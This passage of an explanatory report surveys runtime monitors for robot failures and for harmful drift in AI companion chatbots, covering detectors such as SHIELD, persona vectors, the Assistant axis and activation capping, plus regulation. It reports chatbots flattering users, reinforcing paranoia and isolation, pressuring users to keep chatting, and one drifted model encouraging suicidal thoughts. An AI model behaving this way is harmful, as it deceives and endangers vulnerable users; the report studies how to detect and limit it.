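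One of the monitors in *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) counted the steps since the gripper had last moved more than a centimetre. It ranked failures above successes 98% of the time over whole runs, but only 64% of the time when the researchers considered only the early part of each run.

Checks on electrical current can run on very small computers. *Fully Autonomous Z-Score-Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs* (2026) describes a system that learns what is normal and detects anomalies entirely on an STM32 microcontroller. It calculates how many standard deviations a reading lies from the mean. If a motor draws 0.4 amps on average with a standard deviation of 0.05, a reading of 0.65 is five standard deviations above the mean. The test ran for 14 days on a minifridge and took a reading every 30 seconds. A robot would need much more frequent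 readings, because a jammed gripper can do damage in less than a second.

The survey *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (2025) explains that limits on memory, power and delay often determine which method a small device can use. SAFE's network has only one or two layers, and the progress probe has about 2,000 parameters, but both need the internal activity of a much larger policy, such as π0.5, which has 3.6 billion. A robot vacuum or toy is unlikely to have the hardware for that, so the policy and its monitor would have to run on a server. The limits on current, tilt and time should stay on the robot, where they still work if the connection fails. Comparing robots with their neighbours helps to find faulty members of a swarm, but this is not possible for a robot working alone.

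Vision-language models need even more computing power. Robometer took about half a second per check on a workstation graphics card. *FailBench* (2026) compares 13 failure detectors and links their mistakes to the difficulty of telling an object's rough movement from physical contact.

### When an alarm is worth acting on

An accurate alarm can still make a robot less useful. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues assigned a penalty of 1 to stopping and restarting a simulated robot, and 0.1 to a typical successful run. About 14% of one policy's runs failed. Unless a monitor stopped it early, a failed run continued until the time limit, which carried a penalty of about 0.23. The robot needed a restart either way.

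In 1,000 runs, a monitor that stopped all 137 failures immediately would save about 31 units if it raised no false alarms. Each false alarm would add about 1.24 units, because it requires a reset and another attempt but saves a little running time. Just 25 false alarms, or 2.9% of the 863 successful runs, would therefore cancel out the savings. For the other main policy, the break-even rate was between 2.0% and 2.4%.

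Real monitors did much worse. A version of SAFE with a threshold set for 5% false alarms had a false alarm rate of 26.5% on new runs, and using it to trigger resets gave worse results than never intervening. Stopping at step 168 of 220 did about as well as never intervening.

These results depend on the kind of failure. Every failure in the simulation was a timeout, which wasted time but broke nothing. If failure could mean a broken glass or an injured person, far more false alarms would be acceptable. With deliberately weakened policies, failures were more common and the SAFE-style monitor saved money in three of six tests.

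### What the robot should do next

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a test of a protective stop, which halts an arm and locks its joints. In 180 runs with faults, the stop cut the number that became unsafe from 83 to 19. It did not help the arm finish its task, and the number of completed runs fell from 12 to 10.

Stopping can itself be dangerous. A two-legged robot may fall if its motors switch off, and an arm that locks while gripping someone's hand keeps hold of it. In a swarm, a stopped robot can hold back the others. Developers therefore need to choose a safe response for each situation, such as lowering a load before stopping or releasing the gripper while the arm stays still.

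A recovery movement can also help or harm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failed runs from saved points to see what could still work. In 14 of one policy's 66 failures, carrying on from at least one saved point had a reasonable chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm paused, released any object it was holding and backed away before the policy resumed, raised the number to 34. With a weakened policy, however, replacing continuation with the same script reduced the number from 51 of 87 failures to 41.

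*ActFovea* (2026) describes a system that chooses its response according to the fault. If camera images arrive late or the arm's movements drift, it prepares a corrected input and checks the resulting plan before the robot continues. The success rate rose by 9.8 percentage points with delayed images and 7.0 with drifting movements. If the camera keeps sending an old image, the system cannot rely on that image to guide a recovery, so it starts a limited shutdown procedure, as it did in every trial with frozen images.

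### The case for an event recorder

After an alarm or an accident, somebody has to find out what went wrong. In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a rugged unit that continuously records sensor readings, motor commands and relevant internal states, all with the date and time. New data overwrite the oldest. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep only 30 seconds. For a social robot such as Pepper, the record would also include the robot's position and whether its internet connection was working.

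Sensor readings and motor commands show what a robot did, but often not why. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that investigators also need the sequence of internal states just before an accident. In a vision-language-action model, those states are lists of numbers that few people could interpret. The monitor's score and threshold would be easier to use and take almost no storage. If developers also recorded how each run ended, they could calculate the false-alarm rate in real use and see when a threshold had stopped working.

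Storage is not a serious obstacle for basic readings. Fifty readings of four bytes each, recorded 50 times a second, would fill about 860 megabytes a day. A common format matters more, because without one, investigators would have to decode each maker's records and might find the reading they needed missing. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) offers a draft open standard.

Such a standard has to specify how much data to keep and how to protect people's privacy. Thirty seconds might be enough to explain a fall down the stairs but not 25 failed attempts to dock. A full day of sound and video would cover both, but it would also record everyone in the house.

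## Detecting harmful drift in companion conversations

A robot needs an event recorder before anyone can study what led to an accident. The company behind a companion app usually has access to every message already, but it finds it hard to know what to look for, because a conversation can become harmful even when each message seems harmless on its own.

Suppose a user tells an AI companion that they are too tired to meet their friends, and it replies that a quiet evening sounds restful. The user keeps cancelling plans over the next two months and gets a similar answer each time. A filter that checks one message at a time will pass every reply because each is kind and reasonable on its own, even though the companion has approved every step of the user's withdrawal from other people.

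Users' moods during chats can be misleading too. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) had 102 adults chat with role-playing companions for a week and then stop for a week. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety often felt better while using the companions, but their moods fluctuated more, and some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. An app that asked users how they felt during a chat would have recorded only the relief. Every participant used a companion, so the study cannot show that the companions caused the later decline.

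### A loop between user and chatbot

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot:

1. A user writes that colleagues may be plotting against them.
2. The chatbot, which training has made agreeable, treats the suspicion as reasonable.
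3. The user takes this as independent confirmation and states the suspicion more firmly.
4. The firmer statement becomes part of the text that the chatbot is continuing, so its next answer is more likely to accept the plot as fact.

Parts of this loop are well supported. Chatbots tend to agree with users, as the April 2025 update to ChatGPT showed, and they adapt to the earlier conversation. The evidence for the whole loop is weaker. Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a worried employee and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's. However, the simulated employee had no beliefs to change, and the researchers had told the chatbot to respond in one of six styles, some of which reinforced paranoia.

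Two of the paper's authors also report seeing similar patterns in British patients with emerging psychosis or mania. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cites a San Francisco psychiatrist who has treated 15 patients with delusions linked to chatbots. These cases cannot establish whether the chatbot use or the illness came first, because a person who is becoming manic may start talking to a chatbot for hours.

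No one knows how common the loop is, and Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative. One is the idea that people are easier to persuade if they think of a chatbot as a person. A study they cite found that changes in people's beliefs depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on whether they thought it was conscious.

### SHIELD, a second model that reads each reply

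One way to detect trouble is to have a second language model read the conversation. Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, built a monitor called SHIELD by giving an existing model a system prompt that describes five kinds of risk:

- **Emotional over-attachment.** The companion claims real feelings or presents itself as irreplaceable.
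- **Consent and boundary violations.** It responds badly to inappropriate advances or blurs the boundary between AI and human.
- **Ethical role-play violations.** It takes part in simulated abuse, coercion or crime.
- **Manipulative engagement.** It uses guilt or other pressure to prolong the conversation.
- **Reinforcement of isolation.** It discourages human relationships or approves of withdrawing from them.

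If SHIELD detects none of these, the reply goes through unchanged. Otherwise, SHIELD adds a warning.

The researchers tested SHIELD with 100 artificial prompts, 18 for each risk and ten ordinary technical questions. Five language models answered each prompt once, and a psychotherapist on the team judged the answers. Of the 497 answers with a complete result, 64 were concerning. SHIELD flagged 38 of these, a sensitivity of 59.4%. It also flagged 22 of the 433 acceptable answers, a specificity of 94.9%. More than half of these false alarms were for answers from Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, so the false-alarm rate depends partly on which model the companion uses.

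Sensitivity depended heavily on the instructions, falling to 29.7% when the researchers replaced the definitions of the five risks with just their names. It depended even more on the choice of monitoring model. Llama Guard 4, which Meta designed to filter unsafe content, flagged none of the 64 concerning answers.

Ben-Zion and colleagues report that SHIELD reduced concerning content from 12.9% of answers to 5.2%. That figure counts every flagged answer as removed, but SHIELD does not rewrite answers or steer the companion. It shows the user a warning, which the user might ignore. The test had no human users, so it did not measure whether warnings help. It also used single exchanges, so it did not test whether SHIELD can detect gradual change.

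### What SHIELD's alarms would be worth

In SHIELD's test, 63% of the alarms were correct. The share would be much lower in ordinary use, because the test included many prompts designed to provoke bad answers. The table applies SHIELD's published error rates to 10,000 replies at three base rates:

| Share of replies that are concerning | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
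| 12.9%, as in the test | 766 | 524 | 443 | 63% |
| 1% | 59 | 41 | 503 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 4 | 508 | 1% |

Someone who received 50 harmless replies a day would see two or three mistaken warnings every day. Many people would soon stop reading them.

Counting flags over a longer stretch of conversation could help. Suppose an app raises an alarm only when SHIELD flags at least five of the last 20 replies. If SHIELD's errors are independent, the app would raise an alarm in about 0.3% of harmless conversations and about 87% of conversations in which half of the 20 replies were concerning. If 1% of conversations had drifted that far, about three-quarters of the app's alarms would be correct. By comparison, if 1% of single replies were concerning, 11% of SHIELD's flags would be correct.

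In practice, the monitor's errors would not be fully independent. A couple who jokingly call each other jealous in a role-play might set it off repeatedly for the same reason. Even so, a run of alarms provides more information than a single alarm, and an app can use that information without a more accurate monitor.

### Signs of overreliance in users' messages

SHIELD evaluates the companion's behaviour, but the user's messages can also reveal a change. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines overreliance as reliance that becomes compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. It does not count affection or frequent use as a problem.

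Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that can appear in a user's messages, such as seeking comfort from the AI, letting it decide whether a feeling is justified, claiming that only it can meet the user's needs, or becoming upset when it steps out of its role. A separate list covers 35 harms to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. This separation lets researchers measure how often reliance and harm occur together instead of assuming that one implies the other.

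The team applied the taxonomy to 114 transcripts that 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated. They left out transcripts that consisted only of story-based role-play, since a character's despair is not necessarily the user's. Three to five people labelled every message in each transcript, and the team kept the labels that a majority accepted.

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 transcripts (63.2%), but in only 9.8% of users' messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with such behaviour. A reviewer who sampled messages at random could therefore easily misjudge how much any one person relied on a companion.

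The readers saw harm in 12 transcripts. It was mostly negative emotion or dependency, and in some cases only anger at a reply. If an app treated any one of the behaviours as a sign of harm, at most 12 of its 72 alarms (17%) would be correct. Some harm may have happened outside the conversations, where the readers could not detect it.

Treating the AI as a real companion was the most common behaviour, appearing in 58 of the 72 transcripts, but also one of the least informative. It included, for example, asking a chatbot about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the behaviour is more informative when it occurs alongside dependence, distress or claims that no one else could take the AI's place.

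The researchers then tested whether three openly available language models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, could find the same behaviours. They scored the models by F1, the measure used in the SAFECAST tests of robot monitors. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one set-up reached the researchers' threshold of 0.70. The scores included 0.70 for treating the AI as a real companion and 0.93 for letting it judge the user's feelings. No set-up found any of the five messages in which users said they did not need to talk to anyone else, or the single message that suggested compulsive use.

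These scores probably overstate how well a live monitor would work:

- One test message in five contained the behaviour in question. In the full transcripts, users let the AI judge their feelings in only 0.7% of messages, so a larger share of alarms would be false. Half of the other test messages were deliberately difficult, which would partly offset this.
- The models received up to five messages from before each test message and five from after it. A monitor in a live conversation cannot read messages that nobody has written yet.
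- The researchers tried many combinations of model and instructions and reported the best for each behaviour, using the same transcripts throughout.

The detectors also judge one message at a time, although with context. Nguyen and colleagues recommend adding up the detectors' results to find patterns that recur or grow, but did not test this. Their data would have made it difficult, because half of the 63 participants with dated records had histories of a few hours at most.

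### Measuring drift inside the model

A developer with access to a language model's internal activity can use it, along with the chatbot's words, to look for persona drift like that of the toy bear Kumma. As with the learned robot policies, this activity consists of long lists of numbers at each layer of the network.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to find the part of a model's internal activity connected with a trait. The method starts from a plain description of the trait, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The model then produces one group of answers that display the trait and another that do not. The persona vector is the average activity for the first group minus the average for the second.

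A small example with two numbers instead of thousands shows how this works. Suppose the average activity is (4, 3) for flattering answers and (1, −1) for candid ones. The difference is (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of (0.6, 0.8). To project a new answer onto this direction, the developer multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the direction and adds the results:

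| Answer | Internal activity | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Typical candid answer | (1, −1) | 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 |
| Early in a conversation | (2, 1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| Late in the same conversation | (3.5, 2.5) | 2.1 + 2.0 = 4.1 |
| Typical flattering answer | (4, 3) | 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8 |

The conversation has moved most of the way towards typical flattery. A monitor could record how far each answer has moved in that direction and raise an alarm if the number stayed high. Developers can also weaken the trait by subtracting some of its vector while the model is running.

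In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to the whole character of a model, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions in the role of each of 275 characters, such as a ghost, a consultant or a jester, with five system prompts per character. It also answered them as its normal self, the helpful "Assistant" that its training had produced. The researchers discarded answers that did not fit the assigned role. The Assistant axis is the average activity for normal answers minus the average for fully role-played ones. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual character.

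They then had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 for each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the Assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The lowest projections tended to follow messages that disclosed emotional vulnerability or pressed a model to describe its own inner experience.

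Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, so drift may carry over less from one answer to the next than its name suggests. The content of that message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in the next answer's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. The user's message may itself respond to what the chatbot wrote earlier, so a feedback loop could still drive the drift. Developers could test how long drift persists by returning a drifted model to a coding question and measuring how quickly its projection recovers.

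Distance from the Assistant is only a rough guide to harm. In another experiment, the researchers had a model play a character in one turn and then asked it a harmful question. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But demons gave more harmful answers than angels, although both were about equally far from the Assistant.

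This is a serious complication for companion apps, whose system prompts tell the model to play a character. A chatbot playing a pirate could be far from the Assistant while behaving exactly as its developer intended. The developer could instead measure the pirate's usual position in ordinary conversations and look for departures from it. Lu and colleagues measured drift in conversations without a system prompt, so it is unclear how well this would work.

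The axis can also be used to limit drift. Activation capping sets a minimum projection τ (tau) and corrects the activity h whenever it falls below that minimum:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is a vector of length 1 along the axis, and h·v is the projection. If τ is 3 and the projection is 1, the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 3. If the projection is already 3 or more, nothing changes.

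In one simulated conversation, Llama drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, and capping reduced this harm. In a larger test on Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores for following instructions, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. That test's prompts told the models to play a harmful character, so the result is better evidence about misuse than about gradual drift. Capping might also make a companion less convincing as its character, because it pulls every character towards the same Assistant.

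Both methods need access to the model's internal activity. A company that runs its own copy of an open model has that access, but one that rents a model over the internet usually does not and would have to rely on the text of the conversation, as SHIELD does.

### What providers check

In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator ordered four companion services to explain their safeguards. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers July to September 2025 and relies on the companies' own answers, which the regulator did not verify. The checks in the table looked for child sexual abuse material, self-harm and pornography:

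| Service | Users' messages | Chatbot's output | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Checked on all models | Checked on all relevant models | 37 |
| Chai | Not checked on some models | Not checked on one model | 6.5 |
| Nomi | Not checked on some models | Not checked on some models | None dedicated |
| Chub AI | Checked on some models, for child abuse material only | Not checked | None dedicated |

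Even complete checks of this sort would not flag a companion that approves every time the user cancels plans for the evening. eSafety also asked about sentiment analysis, software that classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. None of the four companies used it, though Character.AI said it was developing such a system. Chai argued that it was the wrong tool for fiction and said it classified the user's intentions instead. Nomi said that a well-trained language model could recognise distress by itself. Sentiment analysis might catch a user's growing despair, but it could miss a delusion if the chatbot agreed with it and the conversation stayed cheerful.

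The companies gave outsiders little usable information about their tools' accuracy. Chub AI had no figures for its error rates. Nomi said that it no longer recorded some figures and did not know others. Chai described its error rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said it measured performance in other ways. Without a false-alarm rate, nobody can do the calculation in the SHIELD table for these services.

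Since then, Chub AI has withdrawn from Australia, Character.AI has ended open-ended chat for Australian users under 18, and Nomi has reported improvements in detecting self-harm and child abuse material.

OpenAI's published policy, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes automated detection, user reports and human review of flagged content. Detection does not always prevent harm. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's messages about gun violence. The company banned the account but did not tell the Canadian police. After the attack, it discovered that the attacker had opened another account.

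### Companion laws in California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243 (2025), bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol to stop it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Operators must publish the protocol, which must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. They must also make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it was. From July 2027, operators must send the state an annual report that contains no personal information about users. People harmed by a violation can sue.

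New York's AI companion law took effect in November 2025. As enacted, it requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a person, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours during a long one.

California added stricter protections for children on 10 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119. The law will require chatbot operators to notify parents in certain cases if a child threatens self-harm. According to the L.A. Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026), lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI, which his parents are suing, supported the bill.

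According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. Those that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. By default, a child's companion may not keep memories from one conversation to the next, although the rule differs for those aged 16 and over. Use is limited to one hour without a break and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. These defaults could weaken a feedback loop even if nobody detected it, because the chatbot would start each conversation without the child's earlier statements.

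SB 1119 requires a crisis protocol from 1 July 2027 and independent safety audits from 1 January 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Five Children's Online Privacy Laws*. SB 867, which Newsom signed on the same day as SB 1119, bans the manufacture and sale of toys containing companion chatbots until 2031 instead of relying on filters in the toys.

AB 1988, by contrast, was still a bill when the committee analysed it in April 2026. It would require operators to look for statements that suggest a user really intends to harm themselves or others, judging them in context and not by keywords alone. The first such statement would trigger a warning and details of a crisis line. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would have to stop replying until a human moderator had read the exchange and decided what to do. A trade group opposed the bill because it considered California's definition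 of a companion chatbot too broad, and recommended New York's instead.

### The cost to privacy

Every monitor described here has to process conversations that people may never have shown to anyone else. Users in the donated transcripts wrote about infidelity, sexuality, money and wanting to die, and about partners and relatives, who had not agreed to have their lives examined. Nguyen and colleagues warn that monitoring could itself become surveillance, particularly if a company kept a lasting profile of each user's weaknesses. The company could use such a profile to protect users who are lonely and easily persuaded, but also to sell them subscriptions.

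One reply to privacy objections is that companies already use these conversations for other purposes. Chai, Character.AI and Nomi told eSafety that they trained their models on customers' chat histories. It is hard to accept that use and still object to a safety check on privacy grounds. But this is equally a reason to limit the training, and people who agreed to one use of their messages have not necessarily agreed to another.

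Monitoring need not expose much text to human readers. Nguyen and colleagues ran their detectors on their own machines, so no outside AI company received the transcripts. A monitor based on the model's internal activity could keep one number per reply and delete everything else. The company running the companion could use the scores only for safety work, erase them after a few weeks and tell users what it measures. A person would still have to read part of a conversation to check whether a serious alarm is correct. If the alarms were as unreliable as SHIELD's, nothing would have been wrong for most of the users whose chats a moderator opened.

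Nguyen and colleagues argue that more severe responses should require stronger evidence. A companion that notices a user repeatedly asking it to decide how they feel could ask for the user's own view before giving an opinion. If the alarm was false, the user has lost only a few seconds. Restricting an account or contacting someone else needs much stronger evidence, and the researchers would not allow either based on automated detection alone.

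People also disagree about what counts as harm. A chatbot may be one of the few sources of comfort for someone who is housebound or estranged from their family, and a monitor that keeps urging that person to see friends could be useless and hurtful. Nguyen and colleagues want users and clinicians to help set the thresholds. Parental alerts raise a similar difficulty, since a teenager who expects the app to contact a parent may stop mentioning self-harm to it.
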